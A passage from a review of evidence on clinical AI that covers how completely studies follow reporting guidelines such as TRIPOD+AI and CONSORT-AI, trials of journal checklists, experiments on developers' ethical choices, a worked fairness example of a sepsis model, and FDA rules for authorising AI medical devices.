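Scores on TRIPOD+AI vary for similar reasons. The machine-learning studies of covid-19 averaged 28%. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* found a median of 65% in 30 studies of oesophageal cancer, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found an average of 60% in 28 studies of cancer patients. The covid-19 reviewers gave no credit for partly reported items. They also included only studies that developed a model and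 validated it internally and externally, so each study had more to report. Haste during the pandemic may also explain some of the gap, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published scores.

Even within the covid-19 review, the main comparison is unreliable. Partheniadis and colleagues found that studies using conventional statistics did better, at 38%, but they scored those studies against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and the machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI. On the item about interpreting results, 30 of 31 conventional studies passed and all 22 machine-learning studies failed. A split that extreme probably has more to do with the two checklists, or how the reviewer applied them, than with the studies' authors. Every study in the review also came out before TRIPOD+AI, so the 28% measures how much of the information later listed in that guideline the authors happened to report.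 Timing doesn't fully explain the poor reporting, though, because the 2015 checklist was available for the conventional studies and they still scored only 38%.

A common scoring method would make adherence results easier to compare. In *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues divide the guideline into 37 items and 136 smaller elements, with scoring rules for each and separate forms for developing a model, evaluating one and doing both. Reviewers would still need to show that they apply the rules consistently. Koçak and colleagues found that only three of the 28 CLAIM reviews with more than one reader had analysed the readers' reliability. For now, it seems right to keep results from different methods separate, as *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026) does. This review of AI for joint replacement reports two adherence results side by side but does not combine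 them, because they came from different instruments, samples and periods.

### Do the missing items matter for safety?

The clearest example of an important omission is poor-quality input, which none of the 72 applicable generative AI reports fully described. Even with partial credit, the average report satisfied only 5% of the questions about it. In the chatbot study described in the first section, people using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone, so what patients type or forget to mention may be one of the main hazards of a medical chatbot.

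Ko and colleagues argue that the item itself is partly to blame. Its developers had scans and measurements in mind, where software can detect a blurred image or an empty field. A chatbot's input is what patients write during the trial, which is harder to screen beforehand. This is a fair excuse, but poor input can still lead to unsafe answers. A trial report could still explain whether the chatbot asked for missing details and what happened when a patient's message was too vague to answer safely.

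The item also concerns privacy. Ko and colleagues note that ChatGPT's public web interface does not comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so a basic question is whether a trial sent patients' details through it. Eight reports addressed these matters partly, and none fully.

Error analysis matters because a model can perform well on average and still fail dangerously in some patients, as the sepsis model does when it misses those without a fever. Only two of the 19 primary care trials reported an error analysis. Zhong and colleagues also examined 21 trial protocols, and only five described plans to identify and analyse errors or explained why there were none. This suggests that many teams never planned an error analysis, rather than doing one and leaving it out of the paper.

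Reports on tools for the public were particularly weak. All 23 generative AI reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, including what training or instructions users had for interpreting it. Only six of the 38 reports on tools for patients and other laypeople did, although these reports need the explanation more because laypeople are the least able to recognise a bad answer.

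Many studies also fail to address fairness. About 17% of the oesophageal cancer studies considered it. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviewed nine studies of software that reads breast cancer pathology reports. One study fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not mention it.

Some reporting gaps are unlikely to harm patients. For example, only three of the 22 machine-learning papers on covid-19 had a title that met TRIPOD+AI's requirements. Researchers may also have done work that they didn't report. A team may have handled its missing data well without describing how, but a hospital considering the model can't tell from the paper.

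### Have the guidelines improved reports?

*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) is the most direct test of TRIPOD+AI so far. It compared 214 orthopaedic abstracts from the 18 months before the guideline appeared in April 2024 with 308 from the 18 months after.

| What the abstract should contain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A named measure of performance | 96.7% | 98.4% |
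| Numbers of both participants and outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Performance with a confidence interval | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no abstract in either period met all four criteria. But the study does not rule out every benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the second row, calculated from the published counts, runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 16. The result for reporting confidence intervals in abstracts is more discouraging, because the data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 5 points.

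Singh's study also has limits that would tend to hide an effect. Eighteen months is so short that many authors in the later group must have done their research, and in some cases submitted their papers, before the guideline existed. Abstracts have little room for detail, so full papers could have improved while abstracts stayed the same. One person did all the scoring, and orthopaedics may not be typical.

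Studies covering longer periods don't find much more improvement. Koçak and colleagues found that imaging studies published after CLAIM appeared in 2020 reported a higher share of applicable items than earlier ones, but adherence did not rise with publication year after that. Ko and colleagues found no item on which reporting differed by year between 2023 and 2026. The improvement around 2020 is weak evidence that CLAIM improved reporting, because journals, software and researchers' experience were changing at the same time.

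Reports that cite a guideline are more complete. Nine of the 74 generative AI reports cited CONSORT-AI, and they contained 64% of applicable items, compared with 47% in the rest. But careful authors are probably more likely both to cite a guideline and to describe their work fully, so the comparison doesn't establish Ko and colleagues' conclusion that enforcing the guideline would fix some of the gaps.

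In the earlier review of 65 trials, those in journals that required the general CONSORT 2010 checklist reported a median of 86% of the AI-specific items, against 79% in journals that required no guideline, even though CONSORT 2010 contains none of those items. At least part of the difference presumably comes from stricter editors or better authors, as Martindale and colleagues suggest. The same could be true of reports that cite CONSORT-AI.

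This problem also affects the older evidence that inspired the AI guidelines. The CONSORT-AI statement, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), credits the original CONSORT with a substantial positive impact on trial reports. A systematic review had linked journals' endorsement of CONSORT with better reporting, but this could be because better journals endorse guidelines sooner. Randomised trials avoid the problem, and researchers have run some on journals.

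### When journals ask for a checklist

A journal that "endorses" a guideline may only mention it in its instructions to authors. It can also require authors to submit a completed checklist, and have somebody compare the checklist with the paper. Few journals even mention a guideline for AI studies. Of the 52 journals that published the 65 early trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, although the group behind the guideline had contacted the editors of more than 110 journals. Only four of the 53 covid-19 studies appeared in journals that suggested using TRIPOD.

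IICARus, a randomised trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*, tested the second step using ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research that many journals had endorsed without much effect. The trial, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to normal handling or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist, with the page where each item was covered. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Trained assessors scored the 672 accepted manuscripts without knowing which group each was in.

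No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper reported 39.5% of the relevant items if its authors had received the request and 36.8% if they had not. Of the 38 items, only the description of how the animals lived clearly improved, with reporting rising from 52% to 74%. The median time a paper spent in the editorial office, including the time its authors took to complete the checklist, rose from six days to nine.

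A more convenient checklist improved reporting only modestly, if at all, in one study. WebCONSORT was an online tool that asked authors about their trial and combined the main CONSORT items with those from any relevant extensions, the supplements for particular designs and treatments. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested it at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Authors who got the customised checklist reported 51% of a selection of important items, compared with 47% for those who got only a tool for drawing a flow diagram. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to 10 percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible, but the 15-point gain the researchers had hoped for is not plausible.

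The researchers had to exclude 39% of the manuscripts registered in the trial, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials, although journals were supposed to invite only authors reporting such trials. In nearly a quarter of the rest, authors chose the wrong extension or missed one they needed. *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* (Cobo and González, 2016) calls for research on how to improve the performance of editorial staff, which seems sensible.

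A completed checklist can even mislead. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* describes three published papers whose guideline checklists did not match their contents. For example, authors had marked the health of the animals as "not relevant". Three papers are a tiny sample, but they illustrate why an editor shouldn't treat a completed checklist as proof of compliance.

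### What closer checking would cost

Ordinary peer review does not reliably catch incomplete reporting. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) compared it with checks by 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. After online training, each checked one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer, which covers eight areas of CONSORT and whether the trial's main outcome had changed since registration. Experienced systematic reviewers supplied the correct answers.

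The beginners using COBPeer caught 86% of the incompletely reported areas, while the journals' usual reviewers mentioned 20%. The beginners also caught 61% of switched outcomes, compared with 11% for the usual reviewers. But they raised more false alarms, objecting to 39% of adequately reported areas, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the usual reviewers, whose job was to judge the whole paper rather than fill in a form.

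This study examined detection, so it does not show that authors would then fix their papers. Some evidence suggests they might. Hair and colleagues cite research in which ten *Nature* journals made a checklist compulsory at the first revision, and their reporting then improved relative to comparable journals. They also cite earlier work in which assessing compliance during peer review improved reports.

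The obvious obstacle is the time that checking takes. The researchers asked the beginners to spend no more than 30 minutes on each manuscript, not counting the training. *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 papers on animal research a year around the time of IICARus. Checking each for half an hour would take 2,500 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs, and the journal would also have to check revisions and manuscripts that it later rejected. COBPeer covers only nine points, whereas the scoring tool for TRIPOD+AI has 136 elements. False alarms would also take up authors' time.

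David Moher, who led the guidance on developing reporting guidelines, complains in *Lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic and recent developments* that journals generally train neither peer reviewers nor editors. When he proposed evaluating a training course for reviewers, publishers were very interested but offered little money. Software might do a first check of manuscripts more cheaply. Singh suggests automated screening during peer review, and Koçak and colleagues suggest using language models to score adherence to CLAIM, but neither tested the idea.

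IICARus, WebCONSORT and COBPeer did not involve AI guidelines. But authors and editors work in much the same way in clinical AI, so checklists that nobody verifies very probably fail to improve reporting there too. Choosing the right checklist is likely to be harder, since WebCONSORT offered only six extensions and AI researchers have more than two dozen guidelines to choose from. Editors may also be less able to judge whether a checklist answer is adequate, for example whether a model's name is enough to identify its version.

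The only item that improved in IICARus was the description of how animals were housed and fed, which researchers already knew and only had to add to the paper. Similarly, researchers who test a chatbot usually know, or can look up, which model they used, on what dates, and whether they reached it through a website or a programming interface. A request at submission might get those details reported. It can't produce an error analysis that nobody planned or a sample size calculation that nobody made. Researchers need to be asked for those before the study begins, perhaps by a funder or an ethics committee.

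## Do reporting guidelines change how systems are designed?

No published study seems to have compared the clinical AI systems that developers build with a reporting guideline to those they build without one. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with developers and from experiments on codes of ethics and technical advice, mostly outside medicine. It suggests that general reminders do little to reduce bias in software and that better data matters more.

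### Which ethical principles do the guidelines cover?

A guideline is unlikely to make developers think about a principle such as human oversight if none of its items covers it. The broadest check of coverage is *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, which compared 46 documents with UNESCO's ten ethical principles for AI. For each principle, the reviewers gave a document two points for direct guidance, one for an indirect mention and zero if it didn't mention the principle. Only five documents got at least 80% of the available points, and four got less than 10%.

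| UNESCO principle | Share of available points | Documents that could have mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and education | 71.1% | 32 to 45 |
| Transparency and explainability | 70.0% | 32 to 45 |
| Proportionality and safety | 63.3% | 29 to 45 |
| Adaptive governance involving many stakeholders | 33.3% | 15 to 30 |
| Human oversight | 24.4% | 11 to 22 |

These percentages are almost certainly shares of points, not of documents. All five match whole numbers of points out of 90, the maximum for 45 documents (one of the 46 seems to be missing), whereas 70% of 45 or 46 documents is not a whole number. The last column, calculated from the points, gives the range of documents that could have produced each score. Although human oversight scored 24.4%, nearly half of the documents may at least touch on it.

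The reviewers called a document methodologically rigorous only if it covered both external data and study design, and five of the 44 (11.4%) did. Vinay and colleagues graded how carefully experts wrote each document, and the two sets of ratings point in opposite directions. Two of the five "rigorous" documents, CLAIM and a set of minimum reporting standards called MINIMAR, are in both reviews, and Vinay and colleagues gave both low scores for rigour of development. MINIMAR scored 18%, lower than CLAIM. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI scored much higher, but the first reviewers credited neither with anything on external validation, which seems harsh on TRIPOD+AI at least.

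A bigger problem is that the reviewers counted papers that are not frameworks. The 46 include an audit of one company's documentation, a systematic review of prediction models in primary care, a simulation study of sample sizes and an overview of AI in dentistry. They also include a development protocol for a tool that did not exist yet, which the reviewers' criteria should have excluded.

These choices affect the headline results. The five top scorers are *AI4People*, a general manifesto on AI and society; a Pan American Health Organization guide to writing prompts; ethics checklists for psychiatric research and for generative AI; and a checklist for research on AI in medical education. None is a main guideline for studies of clinical AI. One of the four lowest scorers is the primary care review, which was not intended as ethics guidance. The scores therefore reflect whether a document is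 about ethics more than how well reporting guidelines cover it.

A low score isn't always a fault, even for a real guideline. Researchers writing a paper cannot set up a national system of governance, and they must follow privacy law whether or not a checklist repeats it. It makes sense for a reporting guideline to concentrate on what researchers can observe and describe.

Failing to report human oversight is harder to excuse, because researchers can describe it. The sepsis team could report who was allowed to overrule an alarm and how often they did. DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI cover how people work with a system, but they apply once a team is trying its model on real patients, when the main design decisions have usually been made.

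### How disclosure could reach the design

If the sepsis team reads TRIPOD+AI before it extracts any hospital records, it learns that it will have to report results for key subgroups, so it makes sure that the data include ethnicity and enough patients from each group. It might also work harder on a weak result because it will have to publish it. SPIRIT-AI could have a similar effect on the trial, because the team has to describe its planned error analysis in the protocol, while it can still change the plan.

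For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026) held two focus groups with 13 people who work on medical AI at five US academic institutions. One participant had studied ethics at medical school but ignored it in machine-learning research until a journal's reviewers brought it up, and said, "So that's when I started thinking about it more seriously." The reviewers' comments came too late to shape the study under review, but they may have influenced the participant's next one. The same participant wanted a checklist to consult before starting work.

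Comments from others in the groups show why awareness may not be enough. One said, "I'm not really focused on ethics," and preferred to concentrate on accuracy. Another, who worked on radiotherapy, already knew that a model built only on the team's own data would probably be unfair to Black and Asian patients. This participant would have learned nothing new from a reporting item. The team needed data on more patients, which the participant suggested getting by collaborating with other institutions.

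Timing is the most obvious obstacle, because the model already exists when a journal requests a checklist at submission. Guidance for protocols applies earlier, but most of the protocols Zhong and colleagues examined still had no plan for analysing errors.

Commercial developers may never submit a paper. For *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (2023), Nichol, Sankar and colleagues interviewed 40 people at 15 US organisations, most of them health software companies, in 2019 and 2020. The developers named many possible harms, including biased predictions, breaches of privacy and wasted money, but disagreed widely about whether preventing them was their job. The researchers concluded that robust procedures for assessing these harms did not exist.

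The audit among the 46 "frameworks" suggests that incomplete disclosure does not keep a product out of hospitals. According to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, Lu and colleagues (2022) compared the documentation of 12 models from the records company Epic, all already used in hospitals, with 15 reporting guidelines. They found inconsistent adherence, particularly on external validation, fairness and monitoring. Journals can require this information before they publish a paper, but they do not control what hospitals buy.

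### Experiments on developers

The best-known experiment tested a code of ethics, not a reporting guideline. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and showed them a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

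Each participant then read 11 short scenarios, mostly based on dilemmas that programmers had described online, and chose one of two actions or "unsure". The scenarios covered topics such as collecting users' data, reporting wrongdoing and being honest with customers. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. Excluding the two students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

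The study is limited evidence because it measured what people said they would do, and it let them choose between only two actions. The control group had just heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific ethical prompt with a vague one. The study was also too small to rule out moderate effects. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of those who did not. This difference may well be due to chance, since the researchers ran many comparisons and the students showed no such gap (45% and 47%).

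One scenario in the study resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated on pollution tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built such software, and McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases might influence developers more than codes do. But the study did not randomize who knew about the scandal, so the students who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

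A later experiment is more informative because it examined finished algorithms. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to build algorithms that predict people's scores on a mathematics test from details in a job application. About 80% of the engineers were on a university training course and the rest were freelancers. The researchers knew the true scores of the 20,000 people in the test data, so they could measure each algorithm's errors. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

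The engineers worked under one of four conditions, assigned at random:

- training data from an unrepresentative sample of people;
- training data without that flaw;
- the unrepresentative data, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the unrepresentative data, with the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less variable, but the systematic errors largely remained. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and that group's algorithms were worse than those from engineers who got only the reminder.

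The sepsis team made a similar mistake when it dropped every patient without a lactate test. A guideline that prompts the team to describe its exclusions works somewhat like the reminder, and the experiment suggests that such a prompt would not be enough to fix the model. The comparison is loose because Cowgill and colleagues did not tell the engineers they would have to publish their algorithms' flaws, and the prospect of embarrassment might motivate people more than a reminder does.

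Only one of the recent tests involved people who build AI for health care. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026) had 20 developers plan projects in groups of four and write their ideas on virtual sticky notes. They first planned a research project on how prediabetes turns into diabetes, then a tool for a health system, and then the tool again while imagining they were patients of that health system. Social and ethical issues came up in 5 of 153 notes (3.3%) in the first task, 10 of 138 (7.2%) in the second and 23 of 79 (29.1%) in the third.

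Part of this rise could have come from the order of the tasks, which was the same for every group. By the third task, the developers had already covered most of the technical planning, and the instructions encouraged them to talk about patients. The projects were also hypothetical, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have built a different tool. One developer worried that being a patient was a conflict of interest that could bias the model.

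den Braven and colleagues write that earlier research on whether codes of ethics work "came up empty-handed". That is too strong for codes in general. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

Requiring developers to use an ethics method may make them act more responsibly. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) followed five student projects that had to use RESOLVEDD, a method from business ethics. The students showed more responsibility even though they had no desire of their own to use it. This is weak evidence, since the study covered only five projects and had no comparison group.

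Sinaci and colleagues used the principles of FUTURE-AI, the guidance on building trustworthy medical AI, to design their AI Product Passport. This software only documents models, and they do not report that any of the heart-failure models it was made for changed as a result.

Developers now also delegate programming to AI agents, so guidelines could influence design through the instructions those agents receive. Gao (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 instruction files for coding agents from all kinds of software projects and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them. Most of these statements concerned the developers' own workflow, not the people who would use the software. A hospital team could paste TRIPOD+AI's fairness items into such a file so that the agent has them before it writes any code. Whether agents follow instructions of this kind is untested.

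### A fully reported unfair model

The sepsis model in the earlier example works worse for patients outside the hospital's largest ethnic group. Suppose the team tested it on 500 patients who developed sepsis.

| | Largest group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 400 | 100 |
| Caught by the model | 340 | 60 |
| Missed | 60 | 40 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 85% (81–88%) | 60% (50–69%) |

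The team follows every fairness item in TRIPOD+AI. They describe known inequalities in sepsis care in the introduction and state in the methods section that they took no steps to make the model fairer. They include this table in the results and list the gap as a limitation in the discussion. An assessor would have to give the paper full marks for fairness.

The guideline helped here, because without it the paper might have reported only the overall sensitivity of 80%, which would have hidden the gap between groups. A hospital that mainly serves the smaller groups can now see that the model might miss about 40% of its cases, and can reject the model or ask for a better version. The confidence intervals show that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

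The model itself has not changed. If it detected sepsis as well in the smaller groups as in the largest one, it would miss 15 of their 100 cases instead of 40, so 25 more patients would get a warning. Setting off the alarm at a lower predicted risk in those groups could achieve this. Suppose it raised their sensitivity to 85% but lowered specificity from 90% to 80%. Among 2,000 patients in those groups without sepsis, false alarms would double from 200 to 400, or eight extra false alarms for each extra case caught.

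Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile and whether different thresholds for different ethnic groups are acceptable. The team could instead collect more records from the smaller groups and retrain the model, which would take longer but might avoid the trade-off. TRIPOD+AI doesn't help with this choice and isn't meant to. Requiring equal sensitivity wouldn't solve the problem either, because the team could comply by lowering the model's sensitivity for the largest group.

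### Are the checklists a ritual?

Critics suspect that ethics work often means filling in forms after the real decisions have been made. *Fairness as an afterthought* (2023) cites the journalist Kate Kaye's observation that developers occasionally use fairness tools at the end of development, "as a last box to check". *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) warns that high-level principles such as fairness may be ineffective unless people tie them to specific clinical and technical settings. Reporting items are more specific than principles, but authors can still answer some of them with one sentence written on the day of submission.

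Reporting on fairness as a ritual could also do harm. Editors or buyers who see a completed fairness section may assume somebody has dealt with the problem, and the sepsis team may feel that publishing the table is enough. No study seems to have tested whether this happens with clinical AI.

Defenders can reply that disclosure has to come before correction, because people outside the team can't object to a gap they don't know about. Published evidence of bias does reach developers. One developer whom Nichol and colleagues interviewed mentioned a well-known study of a widely used algorithm that had directed health care resources away from African American patients. That evidence came from a study of the algorithm, not a checklist, but routine subgroup results could expose similar problems earlier. If the numbers are right, a subgroup table that the sepsis team produced only to satisfy an editor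 is as useful to a hospital as one it produced willingly.

The reply is correct, but it only shows that disclosure is necessary. It is a good defence of reporting guidelines when readers have both the power and a reason to act on what they read, such as a hospital choosing between two sepsis models. It is much weaker when a hospital already has the software and nobody checks the paper behind it. The critics mostly object to when teams use the checklist, and a team that reads it before collecting data could get far more out of it.

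Researchers could test that by randomly assigning development teams to receive TRIPOD+AI at the start of a project, along with notice that they will have to publish a full report, and then comparing the finished models on the same unseen patients, group by group. Cowgill and colleagues have shown that such an experiment is feasible with hundreds of engineers. Only two of the 46 documents in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* had undergone any empirical validation, and that work examined whether the instruments were reliable and accurate, not whether using them led to better models.

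## What must a medical AI device show under United States law?

The US regulator, the FDA, can keep a product off the market, whereas a journal can only decline to publish a paper. For most of the clinical AI the FDA authorises, the company has shown that its software is about as safe and effective as a product already on sale, which seldom requires a new clinical trial. Some clinical AI needs no authorisation because it is not legally a device.

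### When software is a device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use. Software is generally a device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whereas software that only books appointments is not. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition to exclude some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exemption. Each software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

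- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

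The sepsis model from the earlier sections fails this test. The transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) contains the FDA's list of examples, which includes software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sounds an alarm. The FDA considers an alarm a specific diagnostic output or directive, and a doctor who must act at once has no time to study how the software produced it. The model's data are also a problem, because the FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, whereas a single blood pressure reading is medical information.

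Another of the FDA's examples counts as a device only because the company disclosed too little. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. But the company does not adequately explain which inputs the software uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables led to a recommendation. The company could presumably take its product outside device law by disclosing all this, which is a stronger incentive than any journal offers. But exempt software needs no application, so the company can decide for itself that it has disclosed enough.

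### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares it with the 2022 version. The biggest change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. The 2022 version said that such software was a device, and that this included software that calculated a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA has deleted both statements. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements.

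One of its examples is a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The score would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic data without established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not specify a cutoff between 24 hours and the longer term. The example also fits the policy awkwardly, since a risk score is not really a recommendation.

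Such software still fails the legal test, but the FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules. This policy is called enforcement discretion, and the FDA could reverse it.

The FDA also relaxed its expectations for what companies should disclose to help clinicians review a recommendation. A summary of the general approach can now be enough, with the most relevant information first and more detail available as appropriate. This may help busy doctors, but it also makes it easier for companies to leave out important information.

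Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's activity that week, which included looser rules for wellness products, a significant shift. Both seem right about different products. Nothing changed for a sepsis alarm, but some slower risk scores no longer need FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

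Sheppard Mullin reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. However, the decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still lists that document among existing policies.

### The three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices need no application. For the rest, the route depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

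| Route | When it applies | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one |
| De Novo request | The device is of a new type, with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus special ones for that type if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | The device's own evidence, normally including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

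In a 510(k) application, the company names a predicate, the existing device that the FDA will compare with the new one. The FDA first checks that both have the same intended use, then compares their technology. A difference in technology is acceptable if it raises no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness and the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

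The sepsis team could try to use Sepsis ImmunoScore as its predicate. This software, for which the FDA granted a De Novo request in 2024, estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. But it is for patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, whereas the team's model checks everyone on the ward every hour. The FDA might well decide that this is a different intended use, and the team would then probably need its own De Novo request. If the FDA granted it, other companies could use the team's model as a predicate, but they would have to meet any special rules the FDA had set for the new type of device, such as required performance tests.

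More than nine in ten authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route. To show equivalence, a company can often run its software on stored scans or records for which the right answers are known, without involving new patients. By law, the FDA must also request only the information it needs and consider the least burdensome way of getting it. Tests on stored data measure accuracy, however, and an accurate alarm may not help anyone if nurses silence it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials, and partly attributes this to the reliance on predicates.

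Comparing each device with an earlier one can also lower standards over time. Suppose the FDA accepts a product whose sensitivity is 2 percentage points below its predicate's because it judges the difference too small to matter. If this happens five times in a row, the last product could miss 10 more of every 100 cases than the original predicate. Newer AI products are probably better than their predecessors more often than not, but the comparison alone does not guarantee this.

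Defenders of the 510(k) route argue that requiring a trial for every small improvement would keep useful software from patients and favour large companies. This is reasonable when the predicate has good evidence behind it and the new product does the same job, but less convincing when the predicate was itself cleared by comparison with an older device.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries when the agency updated it on 4 September 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's total as 1,451. The current total must be higher than 1,614, since the most recent decision on the list dates from 29 June. The FDA also warns that the list is not comprehensive, because it finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. AuntMinnie's *Radiology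 dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found growth was concentrated in specialties that rely on images.

### Changing a model after authorisation

Companies can improve a model by retraining it on new data, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. A company can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees to specified changes in advance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

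For the sepsis model, a plan would work like this:

1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model once a year on recent ward records.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the method of retraining, the tests, the pass marks and how it will tell hospitals about the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes combined.
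4. It submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together.
5. When it later retrains the model, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company documents the change and releases the update without a new application. If it fails, hospitals keep the old version.

The plan could permit retraining to reduce false alarms. The pass marks might be a sensitivity of at least 80% overall, with no drop in any ethnic group, and a specificity above the current 90%, all measured on patients whose data were not used in the retraining. The company should also use new test patients each year, because if it keeps testing new versions on the same patients, one will eventually pass partly by luck.

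The plan could not allow the company to start selling the model for use in children. This would be a new intended use, with different normal ranges for vital signs and different consequences when the model is wrong, so the company would have to apply again.

Congress also requires the FDA to compare a competitor's product with the version of the sepsis model it originally authorised, not one the company has since changed under its plan, if the competitor wants to use the model as a predicate. This guards against one way that approved changes could weaken the system.

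### Binding rules and recommendations

Most FDA guidance documents do not bind companies. In these documents, "should" means that the FDA recommends something, not that the law requires it.

| Subject | Binding | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The four criteria in the law | The FDA's interpretation of them and its examples |
| Entering the market | Authorisation, unless the device is exempt, and any special rules for its type | How to present data on the model and its tests |
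| Changes | Following an authorised plan, or applying again for significant changes | Having a plan, and how to write one |
| After sale | Running a quality system and reporting deaths and serious injuries | Most further monitoring of a model's accuracy |

Companies still have practical reasons to follow the FDA's recommendations. A reviewer can put an application on hold until the company supplies missing information, so ignoring guidance may delay the application by months. A company can use another approach, but it then has to persuade the FDA that its evidence is just as good.

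The most relevant recommendations for AI are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025. The FDA proposed that companies describe their training and test data, keep the two separate, report performance for important subgroups and explain how clinicians will use the output. Much of this resembles TRIPOD+AI, but an FDA reviewer reads the information and can refuse to authorize the product.

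The draft does not appear to be final yet. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Even a final version would consist mainly of recommendations.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

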